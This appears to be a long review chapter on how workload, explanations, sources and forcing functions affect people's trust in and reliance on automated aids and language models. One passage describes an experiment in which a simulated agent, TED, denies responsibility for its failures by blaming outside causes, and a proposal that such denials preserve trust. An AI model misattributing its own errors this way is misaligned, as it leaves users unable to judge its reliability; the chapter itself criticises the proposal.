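Several studies have found that people rely on automation more when their workload is higher. The best known is a deception-detection experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004). *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) summarizes it as linking higher workload to more reliance. Patton cites it for the same conclusion, along with *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2011), which studied how people of different ages used an imperfect automated system.

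Patton suggests that a heavy enough workload almost forces people to depend on the machine, whatever they think of it, because they could not otherwise keep up. *Type of automation failure*, a 2004 thesis on errors by decision aids, offers some support for this. Older and younger adults relied on the aid to different degrees but did not differ in their trust. The thesis attributes the difference in reliance to differences in how much workload they perceived.

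Relying more on a machine under a heavy workload can be the right choice. Suppose a machine is right 70 percent of the time, and a user working alone is right 80 percent of the time when rested and 60 percent when overloaded. She should follow the machine only when she is overloaded. To show that people are misusing a machine, an experiment therefore has to measure how accurate they are without it under the same load.

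In two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people searched X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with a decision aid of high or low reliability. Sometimes they had only 4.5 seconds to inspect an image. Time pressure did not improve the results of people with an aid in either experiment, although earlier research had suggested that it might, by making them rely on the aid more. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

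On balance, these people would have done better by following the aid more. Their main problem was disuse, and time pressure evidently did not stop them from overruling the aid. Rieger and Manzey also found that an aid could reduce the damage time pressure does to decisions, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment of the image. Advice that comes first may lead a hurried person to cut her own search short and so contribute less of what the aid lacks.

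Although some studies find that people rely on machines more under load, Patton cites studies by Tikhomirov and others and by Monroe and Vangsness that found the opposite. The source of the load may explain part of the conflict. A second task divides the user's attention but doesn't affect the machine's accuracy, so she has good reason to rely on the machine more. Harder cases also lower her accuracy, but they may lower the machine's just as much. A driver might sensibly let the car steer while she deals with a crying child, but take over in thick fog that limits the car's cameras as much as her eyesight.

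People may also fail to notice that they are doing worse. In Patton's first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse at two levels of workload and chose whether to use automation. The more their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it. The higher workload changed neither their use of automation nor their self-confidence. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, which used the same task, use depended on how much workload participants perceived.

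These results fit the idea that workload affects a person's choice only when she feels it. Someone who is no longer doing her job well but still feels in control will see no reason to ask for help. Patton cites research in which people were often overconfident, especially on difficult tasks. Such people might turn to a machine later than they should.

A single score for reliance can also hide the effect of workload. Researchers who study alarms often distinguish following an alert from accepting the machine's silence as a sign that all is well. In an experiment by Chien and others that Patton reviews, people followed alerts more under the higher load but accepted silence more under the lower one. In a combined score, these changes might have cancelled out, making it seem that load had no effect.

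### Trust that rises, falls or stays the same

Karpinsky's participants reported less trust under the higher load even though the alarm was 70 percent reliable in both conditions. The researchers reasoned that people who were busy with the target saw less of what the alarm did and got a wrong impression of it. Sato and colleagues wondered instead whether these people had neglected the alarm because doing poorly had no consequences for them. They therefore told half of their own participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did poorly, but did not carry out the threat.

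The table gives average trust in how well the alarm performed, on one part of a longer questionnaire.

| | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Load made no difference to trust overall. Without the threat, trust was lower under the harder tracking task, as Karpinsky had found, but with the threat it was higher. The data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of load depended on the threat as if it did not, which is moderate evidence. The evidence within each group was weaker. With the threat, the data were only 1.9 times as likely if load affected trust as if it did not, and without the threat they were slightly more likely if load had no effect.

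The paper's title refers to "high-workload" scenarios, but participants rated their workload at 51.7 in the harder session and 49.8 in the easier one, on a scale from 6 to 126. Their eye movements suggest that the harder tracking did demand a little more attention. Sato and colleagues note that it mainly required more hand movements, and that a more mentally demanding task might have different effects.

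If the effect is real, it may arise because people who have to depend on a machine want to believe in it. Patton mentions an early proposal by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that depending on automation raises trust for this reason, whereas trust is usually thought to lead to dependence. A person with a lot to do and something to lose needs the alarm more and has more reason to think well of it. Her higher trust would then come from her situation and would not be evidence that the alarm had performed well. Sato and colleagues did find that threatened participants had higher trust, with no measurable difference in where they looked or how well they performed.

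Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn found that people who felt a heavier workload trusted an automated map less. They asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a hypothetical military convoy. The map showed the sites of past bombs and areas of enemy activity, which favoured one route. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another. Students whose workload ratings were one standard deviation higher trusted the map about a quarter of a standard deviation less. Workload ratings did not predict trust in the officer, but students who perceived more risk trusted him more.

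Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy students could not spare the effort needed to judge whether the map was trustworthy. A spoken recommendation is easy to follow, but students had to compare the routes on the map themselves. If so, the machine is not always the easier source to use. A busy person may well ask a nearby colleague instead of using an app that takes six taps.

However, the researchers measured workload but did not vary it, so a student who distrusted the map may have felt more loaded because they thought harder about the choice. Answers to the workload questions were also inconsistent with one another, perhaps because one question was about physical effort in a task done with a mouse. The analysis covered what students thought of the two sources but not which route they chose, so it does not measure reliance.

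Interruptions seem to affect trust less. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking, but not trust in automation*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) varied how many times they interrupted people during a task. The number of interruptions changed how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. An interruption takes time away from a task but doesn't necessarily change what a person sees of the machine while working on it. If Karpinsky's explanation is right, load should lower trust mainly when it gives people a worse view of the machine's behaviour, as a second task on the same screen may do.

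None of these studies supports a general rule that workload raises or lowers trust in machines. The evidence that workload changes behaviour is stronger, though there are exceptions.

### Leaning on easy cues

In his master's thesis, *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, Quinn (2018) predicts that users will over-rely on superficial information in deciding how much to trust a machine when conditions such as high workload keep them from verifying its performance. The prediction is plausible, but he makes it while discussing his results, and his experiment did not test it.

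Testing whether workload makes users rely more on polish would be harder than it sounds, because a person who checks less will accept more wrong answers in polished prose even if polish affects her no more than before. Suppose a chatbot user accepts 80 percent of polished answers and 60 percent of rough ones when she has plenty of time, and 95 percent and 75 percent when she is busy. She now accepts more polished mistakes, but the gap is still 20 points because she has become equally less careful about both kinds of answer. If she had instead accepted 95 percent of polished answers and 55 percent of rough ones when busy, the gap would have doubled, and polish would have had more influence on her.

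An experiment would therefore have to vary both the load and the cue, and preferably record what people check. It could use the method from *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), in which participants had to uncover parts of an X-ray image with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much each person had inspected before deciding. If people under load inspected as much as before but followed a meaningless cue more often, that would be good support for Quinn's prediction.

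Giving an easy cue more weight can be sensible when there is no time to check, provided the cue is valid. Load may do more harm by making people overlook good cues that take effort to use. The tenant can tell at once whether the English sounds natural. To use a published error rate for handwritten letters, she has to find it, understand it and remember that this letter is handwritten. If she is too busy for that, she will judge by fluency alone, even though she gives it no more weight than before.

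The length of a language model's answer complicates the choice between checking and accepting it, a problem that doesn't arise with a lamp or an alarm. A long answer takes longer to check, which raises *c*. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations also made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so length may lower a reader's estimate of *q*. A busy reader then has two reasons to skip the check, but only the extra time is a good one. She could ask for a shorter answer, or check only the claim she intends to act on.

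### Distraction and the search for causes

Research on how people judge each other provides some evidence that distraction impairs causal attribution. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull (1988) showed people silent film clips of a woman who looked anxious. Some viewers learned that she was discussing embarrassing topics, and others that she was discussing ordinary ones. Viewers with no other task took the topics into account, and judged her to be a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Viewers who had to memorize the topics while they watched largely failed to make this adjustment, even though they had the necessary information in mind.

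The usual interpretation is that people attribute behaviour to someone's character quickly and with little effort, but need attention to correct that judgement for the situation. Distraction interferes with the correction, so the initial judgement remains.

Applying this to machines is an inference. People may not explain a translation app's mistakes the way they explain a stranger's nerves, and they may have no quick judgement about the app to correct. But if the same thing happens, a busy user who sees a machine fail on a hard case will treat the error much like one on an easy case. In the earlier example, her estimate of the chance that the machine is good could fall to 14 percent when it should be 44 percent, and she might give up a machine she should keep.

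Distraction would then lead to disuse, whereas skipping checks can lead to misuse, and both could happen to the same person. While she is too busy to notice the machine's errors, they don't lower her trust in it. Once she learns of an error, for example when the landlord telephones, being busy may make her judge the machine too harshly. Karpinsky's participants could all see the alarm's errors if they looked at the gauges, which may be another reason why load lowered their trust, but the researchers did not test this.

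Quinn's experiment comes closer to a test, because it measured both workload and attributions. Students played taxi drivers who had ten seconds to choose each customer, with help from an automated agent called TED. They also had to watch for a particular call sign among others that changed every six seconds, which kept them busy. TED failed on 40 of the 200 trials in each of two blocks. After each failure it either apologized or denied responsibility. For the same traffic jam, it would either apologize for failing to access its traffic feed or blame an unpredictable collision.

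The failures came at random, so neither message gave the real cause. Yet students who read denials blamed the situation more than those who read apologies, averaging 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.0. Only 20 people answered these questions and the difference was barely significant, so it is at most a hint that busy users accept the explanation a machine gives for its errors. Every student had the same second task, so the experiment cannot show whether being busy contributed to this. Quinn also measured how prone students were to complacency, but he used this to check that the groups were similar, not to predict what they would blame.

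The messages also affected trust. Trust averaged 70 out of 100 when TED apologized for competence errors, such as a miscalculated route, and 62 when it apologized for putting the company's interests first and sending the customer to another driver. TED was equally reliable in both cases. Despite the lower trust, the students did not report relying on it any less.

The only difference in workload Quinn found between the groups was that students who read apologies rated the task as more physically demanding than those who read denials. He links this to the idea that an apology takes more thought, because the user has to work out what the machine intended. But physical demand was one of six kinds of workload he measured, and it is an odd place for mental effort to show up, so the difference may well be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is an effect of the messages on workload and would not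 show how workload affects attribution.

A direct test would give only some users a second task, show all users the same errors on cases they know to be easy or hard, and ask what caused each error. It should also record whether they keep using the machine, because Harris's work on apologies suggests that people can change their explanation of an error without changing what they expect next.

Quinn suggests that denials may be the safer message when users have a high workload or cannot verify why the machine failed. This makes sense if the aim is to preserve trust, but it serves users poorly, because a denial they have no time to check will preserve their trust in a bad machine as readily as in a good one.

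## Explanations and other aids to checking

The tenant would check more letters if checking were easier. Suppose the app adds a sentence explaining why she doesn't need to do anything. "Leases of this type normally renew automatically" sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to look up. If the app instead writes "The letter refers to clause 7 of your lease", and she has an English copy of the lease, she can check in a minute whether that clause provides for renewal.

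Clause 7 is evidence from outside the app, so reading it counts as verification. In the checking rule, the pointer to clause 7 lowers *c*, the effort of a check. The remark about leases doesn't change *c*. It only lowers the tenant's estimate of *q*, the chance that the translation is wrong, so it is another superficial cue. The pointer can also act as a superficial cue if it reassures a tenant who never looks at the lease.

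An aid can also make people reject right answers. On yes-or-no questions, suppose the machine is right with probability *r*, and an aid lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by *x* percentage points and of right answers by *y*. The user's accuracy then changes by

(1 − *r*)*x* − *ry*.

If the machine is right 80 percent of the time, each percentage point of accuracy that users lose on its right answers cancels four points they gain on its wrong ones. An experiment that reports only that users accepted fewer wrong answers therefore can't show whether the aid helped.

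### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the machine's answer. In one of their examples, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In another, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader can discover only by reading the rest.

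The explanation of the film review is plausible although the answer is wrong. An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, and a user who notices this may then reject the answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published. Raters who didn't know the results would have provided a stronger test.

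They also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the machine reached its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that language models' accounts of their own answers can give users false confidence. The two positions are compatible, because clause 7 is worth reading even if the app produced its translation first and found the clause afterwards. The tenant would need a faithful account only if she wanted to predict how the app will do on other letters.

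*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In the first experiment, 340 people decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Half of the participants also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

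The highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit in small mazes, which they could easily solve themselves. It made them accept wrong exits less often in the largest mazes. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but found no clear one.

Further experiments varied the explanation and the pay. When written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path, people had to trace them through the maze and accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of 15 people accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

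The highlighted path does not seem to have achieved this improvement by increasing disuse, because people working on the largest mazes also gave more right answers overall. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The experiments also made errors unusually easy to spot, since every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A language model's defense of a wrong answer may contain no such visible error. The tenant can see the model's explanation but lacks the information needed to check it.

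An incomplete explanation may still be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90 percent of a path could save enough effort to improve decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes a study in which partial solutions led people to accept fewer wrong answers than they did with no explanation, though complete solutions worked better.

### Explanations without content

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, they should also respond to a "placebic" explanation, which contains no information. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites a 1978 paper on such explanations by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, about interactions between people, and a 2019 paper by Eiband and others, about intelligent systems. Several later papers repeat the conclusion that meaningless explanations increase trust.

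The evidence on explanations is mixed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones and found that neither kind raised people's reported trust. Explanations lowered reported trust in a system that was right 97 percent of the time. They made no difference for one that was right 3 percent of the time, because people already distrusted it. With a system of medium accuracy, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random, which is roughly what a designer would want.

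Explanations with content don't have a consistent effect on trust either. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found higher trust with every explanation format it tested. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Users who know little about a subject have trouble telling a sound reason from a merely plausible one, and *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led such people in particular to trust wrong information.

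### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim and colleagues tested both explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave only its answer to some questions, and for others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. ChatGPT had written the explanations, and the sources were real and mostly accurate. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

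| What Theta gave | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Minutes per question (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they reduced disuse but increased misuse. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. They did not lower agreement with right answers, which rose by 6 points, though that rise may be due to chance.

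In this experiment, sources alone raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, or one extra right answer in every 12 questions, but people spent about four minutes longer on those 12 questions. Explanations alone raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and added hardly any time.

The ranking depends on how often the model is right. If people's rates of agreement stayed the same, explanations alone would lead to more right answers than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75 percent of the time, because there would be more right answers to accept and fewer wrong ones to catch. A user of such a model would do even better by accepting all its answers. The explanations would improve her results by making her accept more answers, without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

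Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, and they took about twice as long per question.

When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though few people opened them. Some participants wrote that an answer without links was a warning sign, but Theta provided links equally often for right and wrong answers, so their absence didn't suggest an error.

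Outside the experiment, a link may lead nowhere or to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine conversational AI systems and concluded that current designs often treat references as static decoration. Showing the evidence within the answer may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites work in which people engaged more with evidence when the interface did this, for example with a button that opens the relevant passage.

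*PaperTrail* (2026) matched individual claims in a model's answers about research papers with evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance did not change significantly. Evidence next to each claim makes checking easier, but users still have to read it, and several participants were short of time and edited the model's answers very little.

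A careful reader can sometimes spot a wrong answer from faults in its explanation. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's wrong answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

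### Feeling informed and handing over responsibility

An explanation may also change who seems to be in charge of the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was right half the time, and participants never learned the true prices. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. Afterwards, all participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

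On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall. People who felt they understood the AI tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both tendencies were associated with more changes to wrong answers. In the study's statistical model, the indirect effect of felt understanding through trust and responsibility was +0.43. Its direct effect was −0.26, which means that among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better followed wrong advice less often. The total effect was +0.17.

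Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage people to rely on an AI without helping them recognize when they should. The mechanism is plausible because a person who feels that a machine is responsible for the result has less reason to check it. But the total effect of felt understanding on following right advice was also +0.17. Felt understanding was associated with more reliance on both right and wrong advice, and only the separate paths within the model provide evidence that it increased misuse in particular.

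The experiment varied whether people saw explanations, but it only measured how well they felt they understood the AI. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it as clear and competent afterwards to justify what they had done. Felt understanding and trust were so closely related that few people had much of one and little of the other, which makes the direct effect hard to estimate. The explanations were only weakly associated with changes to wrong answers (a correlation of .105), which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

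### Learning a machine's limits by debugging it

A designer can train users to find faults instead of explaining each answer. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They judged ten reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice and the words that had most influenced that advice. Most then "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They corrected the weight it gave to each word, marked its advice as right or wrong, and learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback. Everyone then judged ten more reviews.

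The researchers expected the training to teach people when to rely on the AI, but disuse rose afterwards and misuse did not fall. When people's own first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38 percent of the time before debugging and 30 percent afterwards. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64 percent of the time before and 61 percent afterwards. Accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent. People would have scored 80 percent by following the AI every time.

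The choice of exercises may have contributed to the decline. The AI was wrong in half of the reviews that people debugged but in only a fifth of the others, so the training made it look worse than it was. Disuse increased most among people who saw the AI's worst work first. But before the training, people guessed that the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, and their estimate hardly changed afterwards. He and colleagues also found that the change in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, since the study took 51 minutes on average and people rated the debugging as mentally demanding.

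Debugging differs from being told why a machine errs, because users have to find the faults themselves, which the tenant can't do.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes people stop and think. An AI system can withhold its advice until users record their own answers, make them wait, or ask them why the advice might be wrong.

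When someone like the coin collector decides before seeing the app's answer, her judgement stays independent of the app's, and agreement between them is good evidence only if they are independent. *AI Watchdog* reports that in single decisions, prompts to decide first reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

However, forcing functions can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people given forcing functions accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice. By the formula above, this improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong often enough. For example, a forcing function that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 12 points and of right answers by 4 would raise accuracy by 4 points if the machine were right half the time, but lower it by 2.4 points if the machine were right 90 percent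 of the time.

In two of the experiments in this section, participants still made mistakes even though they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those who estimated the value of cars gave up right answers for wrong ones, and those who judged hotel reviews ignored most of the good advice that contradicted them. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an initial judgement as a safeguard, although their own participants had already done so.

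*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people, especially those who least enjoyed effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such prompts may have made automation bias worse, and notes the risk of alert fatigue among physicians. Doctors who have to justify every routine prescription will soon enter any text that lets them continue.

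*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the most effective prompts frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In line with the checking rule, a designer could reserve these prompts for decisions where a mistake would be serious. They help the tenant little in any case, because a guess about a letter she can't read gives her no basis for rejecting the translation.

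### Stated accuracy and uncertainty

A single accuracy figure takes almost no effort to read and can correct a mistaken view of the whole system. In the speed-dating experiments, people who learned how accurate a model had been relied on that figure instead of on how often the model agreed with them. But the figure applies equally to every answer, so people tend to accept more answers, both right and wrong, when it is higher and reject more of both when it is lower.

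He and colleagues also point out that developers measure accuracy on a set of test cases, and that a machine may do much worse on cases of a different kind. The app's maker might truthfully report 95 percent accuracy after testing it on typed business letters. If the app gets only 70 percent of handwritten letters right, that figure will mislead a tenant whose landlord writes by hand.

Stated uncertainty can differ from answer to answer, so it can reduce misuse without an equal rise in disuse. It does this only when the answers marked uncertain are wrong more often, as in the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues. Kim and colleagues summarize several studies that highlighted uncertain passages or expressed uncertainty in words, and report that only some kinds of uncertainty information improved reliance.

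Like rough prose, stated uncertainty can help a user decide what to check. If the app marks 10 of the 100 sentences in a long letter as doubtful, the neighbour can read those first. The tenant can't tell from the marks alone whether they are in the right places. But if the neighbour occasionally reads a whole letter, he can see whether the mistakes are in the marked sentences.
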